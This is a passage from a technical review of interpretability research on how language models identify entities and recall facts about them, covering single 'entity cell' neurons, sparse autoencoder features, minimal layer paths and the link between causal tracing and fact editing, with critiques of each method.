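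For longer names, the clearest experiment would be to leave attention intact until the last token identifies the entity, then remove it from the next few layers. If related words still appeared, early attention would be necessary for assembling the name but not for storing the facts. This distinction matters because Choe and colleagues recommend that methods for editing facts in Qwen models target attention more than MLP blocks. Their results show that early attention is important for recall in these models, but don't yet show that it stores the facts.

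## Evidence that single neurons identify an entity

The experiments in the previous section removed the outputs of whole MLP blocks, so they don't show whether recognising a particular name takes one neuron or thousands. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain contains grandmother cells, single neurons that each represent one familiar person. Yona and colleagues searched language models for an equivalent, the entity cell, which is a single MLP neuron that responds to one entity and gives access to the facts the model stores about it.

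An entity cell might only identify the entity, while later layers supply the facts. Yona and colleagues propose something like this. Entity cells in this role would be compatible with Hochman and colleagues' finding that recall in Qwen3-8B usually takes several layers.

Yona and colleagues distinguish entity cells from the older idea of knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues (2022) looked for neurons tied to a single fact by using paraphrases of that fact, whereas the search for entity cells keeps the entity fixed and varies the fact. Chen, Dejl and Toni later developed a way to find neurons relevant to a particular question, including one with a long answer, in models such as Llama and Mistral.

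### Choosing one neuron out of half a million

Yona and colleagues recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last mention token in short prompts about each entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump". Some neurons have much larger activations than others, so they first put them on a common scale:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". A $z$ of 10 means that the activation is ten standard deviations above the neuron's usual level. They then gave each neuron a stability score:

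$$S = \frac{\left(\text{mean of } z\right)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

This formula takes the mean and standard deviation over the prompts about one entity. (Both formulas add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.) A neuron scores highly if its response to the name is strong and varies little from prompt to prompt. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate for that entity.

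They did this for 200 popular entities from PopQA: 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, many of them films. They tested seven models and got the clearest results from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and more than half a million MLP neurons. In that model, 99 percent of the entities' top neurons were in layers 0 to 5, roughly the first fifth of the model. Obama's was neuron 10,941 in layer 2. The two exceptions, in layers 22 and 27, were for "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words.

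A neuron's score for one entity doesn't depend on whether it also responds to others, so a neuron that responded strongly and steadily to every name would score high for all 200. Yet in the list that Yona and colleagues published, only three pairs of entities share a top neuron, and each of the other 194 entities has its own. Yona and colleagues don't make this argument, but the lack of overlap is good evidence that the neurons are at least somewhat selective. It doesn't show that each neuron stays inactive for everything else.

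### Two prompts and a preference for early layers

Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and they acknowledge that this can make the choice of neuron unstable. A calculation that isn't in their paper shows how serious the problem could be. For two values $z_1$ and $z_2$, the score simplifies to:

$$S = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2}{2\,|z_1 - z_2|}$$

A neuron with values of 5.00 and 5.01 on two prompts scores about 5,010, while one with values of 20 and 22 scores 441. The second neuron responds about four times as strongly and varies by only 10 percent, but scores less than a tenth as high. Among half a million neurons, some will have nearly equal values on two prompts by chance, and selecting by score may pick one of them. Such coincidences would be much rarer with 20 prompts.

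The score may also favour early layers, a possibility Yona and colleagues don't discuss. Google DeepMind's team found that in early layers, the vectors at most tokens made of letters hardly depend on distant text. "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" differ only in a word before the name, so an early neuron will have nearly the same activation in both, whatever it responds to. Its standard deviation will be small and its score high. The formula can therefore make early neurons more likely to rank highest, even though, as Yona and colleagues point out, the ranking covers all 28 layers and nothing forces it to choose early ones.

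Sixteen of the top neurons in the published list are in layer 0, where only one round of attention could have brought in the rest of the name. Some of them may detect just the last word of the name and rank highly because the rest of the prompt barely affects them. Several belong to names with uninformative endings, such as "Back to the Future", "Doctor Who", "Inside Out" and "Washington, D.C." None of the sixteen passed the later checks, which included an ablation test.

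This bias is unlikely to explain everything. In four models from other families, the top neurons by the same score were spread more widely across layers and were in deeper ones. The bias also can't explain why changing a selected neuron's activation affects the model's answers. To check for the bias, one could divide each neuron's variation by the typical variation in its layer and see whether the top neurons are still in early layers.

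### Reversing a neuron's output

To test whether the model needs these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is normal, using the model's performance on unfamiliar names as a baseline. At −3, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996. The model still wrote fluently.

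Across all 200 entities, 131 neurons passed, meaning that recall about the target entity fell substantially while the model otherwise worked normally. The success rate was 68 percent for places and 54 percent for people. Yona and colleagues call these neurons trustworthy and conclude that they are functionally necessary for recall about their entities.

But a factor of −3 does more than remove the neuron. If the neuron normally adds $a v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is its writing vector, multiplying its activation by $\alpha$ changes the stream by:

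$$\Delta x = (\alpha - 1)\, a\, v$$

Removing the neuron ($\alpha = 0$) subtracts $a v$ once, whereas multiplying its activation by −3 subtracts it four times. Suppose five neurons each supply a fifth of the signal that identifies Obama. Removing one leaves 80 percent of the signal, which may be enough for the model to recall facts about him. Multiplying it by −3 leaves only 20 percent, because the reversed neuron cancels most of what the other four contribute. The model could then fail to recall those facts even if it can recall them without that neuron.

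The control has a similar weakness. Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 has almost no effect where the neuron is nearly inactive, as the Obama neuron may be at the end of "Donald Trump". The comparison therefore shows that the neuron responds more to Obama than to Trump, but not that its writing vector is specific to Obama. A better control would reverse another neuron that is just as active at Obama's name. The paper doesn't raise these objections to the ablation test, and they don't undermine its narrower result that, for most of the entities, changing one neuron can disrupt recall.

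### Switching a neuron on

Yona and colleagues also tested whether a neuron could make the model recall facts about an entity when the prompt didn't name it:

1. They replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?"
2. They set the vector at "X" to an average taken over many entities.
3. They set a single neuron, such as Obama's, to a value based on its activation in prompts with the real name.
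4. They checked whether the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

The value in the third step was:

$$a_{\text{new}} = m + \alpha\,(v_e - m)$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's average activation over many entities and $v_e$ is its activation for entity $e$. At $\alpha = 1$ the neuron has its normal activation for $e$, and larger values of $\alpha$ exaggerate the difference from the average. For each entity, they tried nine values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 200 and reported the best.

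They used two questions for each of the 131 entities with trustworthy neurons, 262 in all. With the real name in the prompt, the model answered 109 correctly by the same criterion. On those 109 questions, injecting the entity's own neuron succeeded on 69 (63.3 percent). Injecting the average vector alone succeeded on two (1.8 percent), as did injecting a different entity's neuron.

The gap between the right neuron and the wrong one is the best evidence for entity cells. If any strong activation at "X" could produce these answers, the wrong neuron should have produced them more often. But the comparison is fair only if the wrong neuron was also given the best of nine factors. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the factor separately for each entity may make the results too optimistic. At a factor of 200, the neuron's activation is 200 times as far from the average as it would be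 in ordinary text. The success rate at $\alpha = 1$ would be better evidence of what the neuron does when the model reads the name.

The average vector also matters, probably because it marks "X" as an entity of some kind, so the neuron only needs to specify which one. Yona and colleagues describe the test in similar terms, as moving an existing entity representation in a particular direction rather than building one from a single neuron. So the neuron is sufficient only in combination with the average vector and the later layers that turn the result into an answer.

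In a separate count, 41 of 79 entities passed with one neuron and 42 passed with several. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that one neuron is usually enough. But they used the same stability score to choose the additional neurons, so those may have been poor choices. Neurons that work only in combination might rank much lower, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can miss them.

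### An entity or a word?

A neuron that represents Obama should respond to any name for him. Yona and colleagues repeated their search with misspellings and other variants of "Barack Obama" and found the same neuron in layer 2 for most of them. "FBI" and the bureau's full name also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. They conclude that the neurons give access to the entity's identity rather than respond to a particular string of tokens.

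Their list of neurons also contains evidence against this, which they don't discuss. Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The Japan pair is less surprising because the two entities are closely related. But Helen is a mythological queen and Atlético is a football club, so a neuron that identifies the city shouldn't be the best match for either. An obvious explanation is that these neurons respond mainly to the last word of the name.

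Helen's entry failed the ablation test, but the entries for Madrid and Atlético passed. Reversing one neuron therefore impaired recall about both the city and the club. A test that uses an unrelated entity as its control would not reveal this overlap, because the city and the club would each look like the neuron's only target.

But sensitivity to the last word can't explain the other results. The full name of the FBI ends in "Investigation", which has no obvious resemblance to the abbreviation, and "Paris" in another script may not share any tokens with the English spelling. Mexico and New Mexico end in the same word but have different top neurons, although only the one for New Mexico passed the ablation test. The neurons may therefore differ in how much of a name they respond to.

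A neuron could also be something between a word detector and a true entity cell. Words for Paris in different languages appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings may already be similar. A neuron in layer 1 could respond to all of them even if no earlier layer has identified which Paris is meant.

Testing whether a neuron identifies an entity rather than its name would require using the same name for different entities. For example, a neuron for the French capital should respond less to "Paris" in a sentence about Texas. The alias tests instead change the name and keep the entity the same. The original prompts can't settle the question either, because "The origin of Georgia" could refer to the country or the state. The 200 entities also include *Cars* and *Up*, whose neurons both passed the ablation test. In "The origin of Cars", only the capital letter suggests that the word is a title.

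### Other models

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, left these neurons largely unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Yona and colleagues found the same top neuron as in the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the ablation test. Because the instruction-tuned model started with the base model's parameters, this is not an independent replication.

Qwen3-8B is a better test because it is a separate model from the same family. Its top neurons were again mostly in early layers, but changing them had weaker effects. Only 42 entities had both a trustworthy neuron and a question that the model answered correctly without intervention. The comparison between Obama and Trump was also noisier, so Yona and colleagues used London and Paris as their example. Reversing the London neuron reduced recall about London more than recall about Paris.

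The results varied more across other families. The table shows how many of the 200 entities passed both tests, with up to five neurons injected per entity. The last column shows how often different forms of a name led to the same top neuron.

| Model | Passed ablation | Also passed injection | Share of all 200 | Same neuron for other forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% | not given as a percentage |
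| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% | 40% |

Neurons that passed the ablation test also passed the injection test about as often in OLMo as in Qwen2.5-7B. But in OLMo, reversing a neuron also reduced recall about the control entity, so its neurons may be less selective. Llama's neurons were the most consistent across different forms of a name, but only five of the 40 passed the injection test, so a neuron can evidently respond to a name quite reliably without being enough to make the model recall anything.

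Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data could explain why Qwen2.5 gives the clearest results. The other models may also spread an entity's identity over more neurons, or have effective neurons that the stability score doesn't select, particularly with only two prompts. The failures therefore don't show that these models lack entity cells, but they mean the evidence for such cells comes mostly from one model.

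### Features for known and unknown entities

Other researchers have looked for entities in the residual stream without assuming that individual neurons represent them. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector from a limited number of parts:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $x$ is the vector in the residual stream, $b$ is a constant vector, and each $d_j$ is a direction the SAE has learned. The number $f_j(x)$ sets how much of that direction is present. Researchers call these parts latents, or features if they seem to have a clear meaning. An SAE has more latents than the stream has dimensions, but its training penalises it for using many at once. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B use about 100 latents at a time.

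Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used SAEs to find out how a model represents whether it knows an entity. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If a model answered at least two questions about an entity correctly, they counted it as known. If it got every question wrong, they counted it as unknown, and they discarded the cases in between. For each latent, they then compared how often it was active at the last mention token:

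$$s_{\text{known}} = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

The two terms on the right are the shares of known and unknown entities that activate the latent. If a latent is active for 90 percent of known entities and 5 percent of unknown ones, its score is 0.85.

Some latents separated the two groups well for all four entity types. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores peaked around layer 9 of 26. One latent responded to "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while another responded to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Unlike entity cells, each of these latents responds to many entities and doesn't distinguish between them.

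The effect of misspellings also differed. "Michael Joordan" activated the latent for unknown entities, while most misspellings of "Barack Obama" activated his usual neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. These results don't conflict, since they come from different models and only a few examples, but they suggest that an early neuron could respond to a misspelled name that the model later treats as unfamiliar.

Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the latents affect what a chat model does. They added a latent's direction to the residual stream at the last mention token and the tokens that end the user's message:

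$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

Adding the direction for unknown entities made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all questions about unknown entities, and it also refused to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the direction for known entities made it refuse slightly less often, and in one case it invented a birth date for Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The added vectors were about twice as long as the vectors already in the stream, so these experiments raise the same concern about unusually strong interventions as the neuron tests did.

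Ferrando and colleagues also removed the unknown-entity direction by changing every weight matrix so that its output had no component in that direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is more direct evidence that the model depends on the direction, because the intervention removes the signal instead of reversing it. The steering effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, by following how features influence one another on a particular prompt. They found both general features for names and features for particular famous people, such as Michael Jordan. The general features activate features for unfamiliar names, and the model by default treats a question as one it can't answer. The features for famous people suppress that default. When the model named the sport that Jordan plays, features specific to him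 contributed to "basketball", but so did a separate pathway, activated by the word "sport", that favoured sports in general.

### Why a sparse feature need not be one neuron

A Michael Jordan feature may look like evidence for a Michael Jordan neuron, but the two differ. A neuron is a fixed part of the model, with its own detecting and writing vectors. An SAE feature is a direction in the residual stream, and many parts of the model can write to it. If we leave out the original embedding, the amount of feature $j$ in the stream is roughly:

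$$x \cdot d_j = \sum_n a_n\,(v_n \cdot d_j) + \text{contributions from attention}$$

Each neuron $n$ in the layers up to this point contributes to feature $j$ by its activation $a_n$ times the overlap between its writing vector $v_n$ and the feature's direction $d_j$. One neuron could contribute 30 units to the Jordan feature, or 300 neurons could contribute 0.1 units each. The same single SAE latent would be active in both cases, but removing one neuron would eliminate the whole contribution in the first case and only a third of a percent of it in the second.

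The "sparse" in "sparse autoencoder" means that few latents are active at one time. It doesn't indicate how many neurons produce each latent. A neuron can also contribute to several features, because its writing vector can overlap with more than one feature's direction.

Circuit tracing usually relies on transcoders. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) explains that they approximate the computation of an MLP block with features that are rarely active. Transcoders are closer to neurons than SAEs are, but they still learn their own features, and one feature can represent the combined effect of many neurons.

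In practice, the gap between neurons and SAE features may be smaller than researchers once assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons can describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features. Around 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise".

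Arora and colleagues also studied a task from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in which the model has to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as the one from city to state, and could change the model's output by altering those neurons' activations. This supports the idea that a few neurons can control a step in recall. But the evidence is for small groups of neurons, and a group that links cities to their states may serve many cities.

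## Evidence that the work is spread over many layers

If entity cells exist, a single early neuron performs an important step in recognising a name. Other experiments suggest that no single layer turns a name into an answer on its own. These experiments measure different things, from the similarity between vectors to the effect of removing components, and some of them support weaker conclusions than they seem to.

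### Does the vector take shape gradually?

Morand and colleagues looked for the layer at which Phi-2 completes its representation of an entity. They calculated the cosine similarity between the vector at the last token of a name and the outputs of earlier layers, including the separate outputs of attention and MLP blocks. No layer stood out as the main contributor. They plot the similarities for a single prompt, "Portugal called up Porto central defender Joao Manuel Pinto", which they describe as representative.

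They also set the output of one attention or MLP block at a time to zero and compared the resulting vector with the original. Outside the first layer, zeroing any single block made no noticeable difference. They conclude that the model builds the representation in a "smooth, iterative, and massively superposed process", which they suggest may result from training with dropout.

But similarity can rise smoothly even if the model identifies the entity all at once. Suppose that one layer writes a vector of length 3 that settles who is meant. Nine later layers then each add a vector of length 1 that has nothing to do with identity and is perpendicular to all the others. After $k$ of these additions, the similarity to the final vector is:

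$$\cos = \frac{9+k}{\sqrt{9+k}\,\sqrt{18}} = \sqrt{\frac{9+k}{18}}$$

The identity vector alone has a similarity of 0.71 to the final representation. The similarity rises to 0.82 after three additions, 0.91 after six and 1 after nine. Every layer seems to bring the representation a little closer to completion, even though the identity was fixed at the start and the later additions might concern grammar or the next word.

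Knockouts in this example would also resemble the results for Phi-2. Removing one of the later additions leaves a vector with a similarity of 0.97 to the original, while removing the identity vector lowers the similarity to 0.71. So if the first layer did all the identifying, knockouts would have a large effect there and almost none in later layers. That is unlikely for a name as long as "Joao Manuel Pinto", since information from the first tokens of a long name usually takes several layers to reach the last token. The first layer may matter only because later layers can't work with raw embeddings. The similarity measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

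They could also miss an important contribution. If a block adds a short vector that separates João Manuel Pinto from other Portuguese defenders, removing it will barely change the overall similarity. Single knockouts also tend to miss work that several blocks share. It would be more informative to remove a block and then use Morand and colleagues' task vectors to check whether the model can still write out the name.

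### Searching for the layers that a fact requires

Hochman and colleagues measured the effect on the model's answer instead of the similarity between vectors. For each fact, they searched for a minimal computation path, a set of layers that is enough to process the entity for that fact but would not be if any layer were removed. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, all with single-token answers that the model predicted correctly. The prompts came from CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues created for their work on editing facts.

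The prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" can illustrate the method's three parts. Each intervention applies to every token of the name.

1. Locking finds where the path ends. The experimenter copies the name's vectors after one layer into all the layers above, so that the name receives no further processing. The end point is the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German". In this example it is layer 9.
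2. Isolating tests a candidate path. The experimenter first runs the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which has the answer "English", and saves the vectors at the name. To test a path through layers 4 and 8, the experimenter feeds Merkel's embeddings directly into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 directly into layer 8. The skipped layers receive the vectors for Gates, so attention from later tokens can find only information about him there. Above layer 8, the model runs as usual.
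3. A greedy search builds the path by taking the longest jump that preserves the answer. Jumping from the embeddings to layer 5 fails, because the model answers "English", but jumping to layer 4 works. From there, the longest successful jump is to layer 8. A jump counts only if the answer also survives locking at the end point, which prevents the model from doing the work in a later layer.

Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without the limit set by the end point, so that it could also use later layers. They call the result an alternative path if it differs from the first, or primary, path. The table shows the averages. Path length counts the embedding as a step. Because the layers are numbered from zero, the depth column adds one to the layer number before dividing by the total number of layers.

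| Model | Path | Final layer | Depth | Path length | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Primary | 4.61 | 18% | 5.91 | 0.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Alternative | 13.93 | 47% | 9.47 | 6.46 |
| Qwen3 8B | Primary | 7.97 | 25% | 7.97 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Alternative | 18.06 | 53% | 10.47 | 10.4 |

The search found an alternative path for 80.1 percent of facts in LLaMA and 82.7 percent in Qwen. Nearly all primary paths contained more than one layer. For some facts, the path ended much later than average, as late as layer 15 or even 20.

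These results are good evidence that a single layer is rarely enough. The evidence that paths skip layers is weaker for LLaMA, where only 33.1 percent of primary paths skipped any, compared with 78.6 percent in Qwen. A typical primary path in LLaMA is the first five or so layers in order. The work is therefore spread over several layers, mostly in the first fifth or quarter of the model, where Yona and colleagues also found most of their candidate entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B.

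Some of these layers may be joining the name's tokens instead of retrieving facts. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama2-7B did not finish joining words of three or four tokens until about layer 5, which is close to LLaMA 3.1's average end point. A comparison with single-token names could separate joining from retrieval, but at least 1,972 of the 2,000 LLaMA prompts contained multi-token names.

A path is minimal only in a limited sense. Each of its layers is necessary when the layers outside the path hold vectors for a different person, but the model may not need that layer for the fact in general if it has another path to the same answer. The search also assumes that a jump that fails when all the later layers run would fail when only some of them do, instead of removing layers one by one from a finished path.

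### What happens along a path

A layer on a path can change the name's vectors, which the next layer on the path then uses, and its attention block can let later tokens, such as "is", collect information from the name. To separate these roles, Hochman and colleagues gave a layer the counterfactual name as input but restored its correct output at the name. The next layer on the path then received the correct vectors, while later tokens could collect information only about the counterfactual name.

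In LLaMA, 50.1 percent of primary paths had at least one layer from which later tokens had to collect the correct information. These paths averaged 7.4 in length, compared with 4.4 for the rest. For alternative paths in LLaMA, the share was 80.6 percent. In Qwen, it was 63.8 percent for primary paths and 82.4 percent for alternative paths.

About 15 percent of all paths needed this transfer in layer 0, which surprised Hochman and colleagues because the model can hardly have retrieved the fact by then. The model may instead move the name itself to later tokens and retrieve the fact there, perhaps through attention heads like those Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

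Further tests checked whether the vectors at the end of the path contain everything the model needs. The table shows how often the model failed to answer correctly for primary paths.

| Intervention at the name | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the vectors above the end point with counterfactual ones | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Use the final vectors above the end point and counterfactual ones below | 44.5% | 56.1% |
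| Use the final vectors in every layer | 37.0% | 62.7% |

The first row shows that the model almost always needs the result of the path, and the second shows that this result is often not enough without the vectors from earlier layers. Some of these failures may occur because later tokens already contain information about the wrong person. That can't explain the failures in the third row, where no counterfactual vectors remain. In that row, however, the lower layers receive vectors that they would never normally process.

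So the end point is the layer at which the name needs no further processing, provided that later tokens have already been able to collect information from the layers below. The complete fact doesn't necessarily become available in one vector at that layer.

Hochman and colleagues also used the Patchscopes method to test whether vectors along the path could produce the entity's full name. This worked for only 12.9 percent of primary paths in LLaMA and 9.1 percent in Qwen. They conclude that a model can often recall a fact without first forming an identity that this method can detect. These low rates are weak evidence that the model skips identification, because writing out a name is a stricter test than telling people apart. Some facts may not require identifying the person, since a surname like "Merkel" is a clue that the answer is "German".

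### What the model does and what it can do

The experiments feed the output of one layer into a much later one, which never happens in an ordinary run. But because each layer adds to the residual stream, sending the output of layer 4 directly to layer 8 has the same effect on that vector as deleting what layers 5 to 7 add. Lad and colleagues had already shown that models tolerate the deletion of single layers fairly well. Most primary paths skip few layers, so the vectors on them probably stay reasonably close to normal.

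This is less likely for alternative paths, which skip an average of six layers in LLaMA and about ten in Qwen. A middle layer then receives a vector that has been processed much less than usual. Because of normalisation, the missing additions can also change how strongly each block responds to the rest of the vector.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention produce vectors outside the model's normal range. This is harmless if the unusual part of the vector lies in directions that later layers ignore, but it is a problem if that part activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer in a way the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers have no ground truth in a real network for telling which interventions succeed for the right reason.

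A successful jump still shows that the model can answer without the skipped layers, which held only vectors for Gates and so can't have supplied "German" from Merkel's name. But the skipped layers may still contribute in an ordinary run, and the path that works during the intervention may otherwise contribute nothing. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the alternative paths could be "degenerate remnants of the training process".

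Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without the counterfactual vectors to test whether these had distorted the results. The skipped layers received the most recent vector from the path. Path lengths hardly changed, averaging 5.88 for LLaMA's primary paths and 8.99 for its alternative ones. But the alternative paths ended later on average, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in LLaMA and at layer 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. The researchers suggest that the wrong name forces the model to compute the answer earlier, before the conflicting information becomes too strong.

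The number of layers on a path therefore seems fairly robust, but the depth of an alternative path depends on the experiment. The search also favours later paths because it always takes the longest jump that works. If a late path exists, the search is likely to find it even if the model also has an earlier one.

Hochman and colleagues also combined the beginning of a primary path with the end of the alternative path for the same fact. At least one new combination worked for 35.4 percent of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8 percent in Qwen. This suggests that different layers can make similar changes to the name's vector, since the later part of one path can often use what the earlier part of another produces. To find out which path the model actually uses, one could measure what each layer adds towards "German" in an unmodified run, then compare the layers on each path with those it skips.

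### Tracing a fact and editing it

If one layer stored a fact, changing that layer should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues used a similar idea to choose where to apply their editing method, ROME. ROME alters one weight matrix in an MLP block so that the block's output at an entity's name leads the model to give a new answer.

Hase and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used causal tracing to measure how much each group of MLP layers helped restore each fact. Separately, they used ROME to replace each correct answer with a false one, editing one layer at a time. They scored the edits by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability they achieved:

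$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because the strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how easily the fact could be changed there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

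These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. On a stricter test, which checked whether an edit also changed the answer to paraphrases of the prompt, the choice of layer explained 27.9 percent of the variation and tracing added only 2.4 percentage points. The main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on nearly all the edits succeeding.

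Hase and colleagues tested whether editing might work at any layer because every layer stores part of each fact. They repeated their analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and the results were almost the same. Tracing predicted editing success slightly better when they added noise to the name and trained the model to give the correct answer anyway, a task that resembles tracing. Even then, tracing explained at most about 3 percent more of the variation.

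Their explanation is that an edit can override information from other layers. They summarise it as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works by changing a necessary step in processing the name, wherever the model stores the fact. If a path runs through several layers, disrupting any of them could change the answer.

This second explanation doesn't easily account for late edits. ROME succeeded at layers 21 and 25 of GPT-J's 28, well beyond the depth where the primary paths end in LLaMA and Qwen. GPT-J may process names over more of its layers, but overriding seems the simpler explanation for edits so close to the output. Hochman and colleagues didn't edit any facts, but their account predicts that edits work better at layers on a fact's path than at nearby layers the path skips, which would be fairly easy to test.

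A newer comparison found better agreement between tracing and editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden tokens using text on both sides, and paired them with ordinary models based on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In both types of model, tracing and editing pointed to the same region, the early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last mention token. This is consistent with the results for GPT-J, because a method can identify the right region on average without showing which layer is best to edit for a particular fact.

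A high rewrite score also doesn't mean that the model has replaced its knowledge. In one example from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, and the model must then judge whether the statement "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true. Success on questions of this kind fell sharply for every editing method, even when the edited model completed the original sentence as intended. The edits may have created a shortcut to a particular word, or the model may use different parameters to complete a sentence and to judge whether one is true.

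### Different components for different tasks

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model uses the same stored fact for different tasks. They first followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints from OLMo-3-7B's training. The tasks included completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing from several answers and judging whether a statement was true.

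If all tasks drew on one store, a fact that the model could use in one task should soon be available in every other task that the model had learned to do. Elhelo and colleagues express this as:

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\text{other tasks}),\; E(t)\big)$$

Here $E(f,t)$ is the first saved version that reliably recalls fact $f$ in task $t$, and $E(f,\text{other tasks})$ is the first that recalls it in any other task. $E(t)$ is the first version that can do task $t$ for at least a quarter of the facts. Of the 1,031 testable pairs of facts and tasks, 47.9 percent violated this prediction. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3 percent.

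A single store could still produce some of these violations if some tasks need a fact to be stored more strongly than others do. Recognising Paris among four cities is easier than producing the name unaided, so a weakly stored fact might be enough for the first task but not the second. The results partly fit this explanation, since facts the model had learned to produce as answers carried over to other tasks much more often than facts it could only recognise.

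The second experiment looked for the parameters involved. For each combination of a fact and a task, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask that selected a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons from the whole model. The training rewarded four properties:

- Necessity: removing the set makes the model fail at this fact in this task.
- Sufficiency: when placeholder tokens replace the name, restoring the set's original activations recovers the answer.
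- Specificity: the set has little effect on the same fact in other tasks, or on other facts in the same task.
- Sparsity: the set contains as few components as possible.

They applied this to five kinds of fact in two OLMo-2 and two Gemma 2 models and tested the masks on prompts that they had not used for training. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and task by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the task. Accuracy for the same fact in other tasks, and for other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8 percent. Restoring the set's activations recovered 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost by hiding the name. (A value above 100 percent means that the model did slightly better than with the original prompt.)

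In the main experiment, Elhelo and colleagues didn't allow the masks for one fact to share components. When they lifted this restriction, the sets still had little in common. They measured the overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ as:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap score is 1 for identical sets of neurons and 0 for sets with no shared members. Sets selected for the same fact in two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.05. Random sets from the same layers had an overlap of 0.004, so the tasks share slightly more neurons than chance would predict.

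The low overlap may partly result from the search itself. Suppose one neuron identifies France, and every task depends on it. Removing that neuron would impair all the tasks, so the specificity requirement would make the search less likely to select it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some components matter for one fact in one task, but it can't rule out a shared entity cell or a shared set of facts. Elhelo and colleagues claim only that models organise facts by task "at least in part".

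The masks also remove components at every token position, so some of the selected components may act at the question or answer tokens instead of at the name. This makes the results difficult to compare with minimal computation paths, which cover only how the model processes the name. The results also don't show that the model stores interchangeable copies of a fact, since each set of components mainly supports its own task.

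When the model could reason in writing before it answered, however, it seemed able to draw on components for several tasks. Elhelo and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-9B with questions about which country a landmark is in. Removing the components for the task being tested lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 percent when it reasoned first. Removing the most important components for another task lowered accuracy by at most 8 percent for direct answers, but by 11 to 31 percent for answers after reasoning. Written reasoning probably helps because the model can state the country in one form and then use that text to answer in another.

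## How superposition affects what experiments see

A neuron that represents a single feature is fairly easy to study, because researchers can see what activates it and test what fails when they remove it. Superposition makes both steps harder, because an experiment on one neuron or direction affects every feature that shares it.

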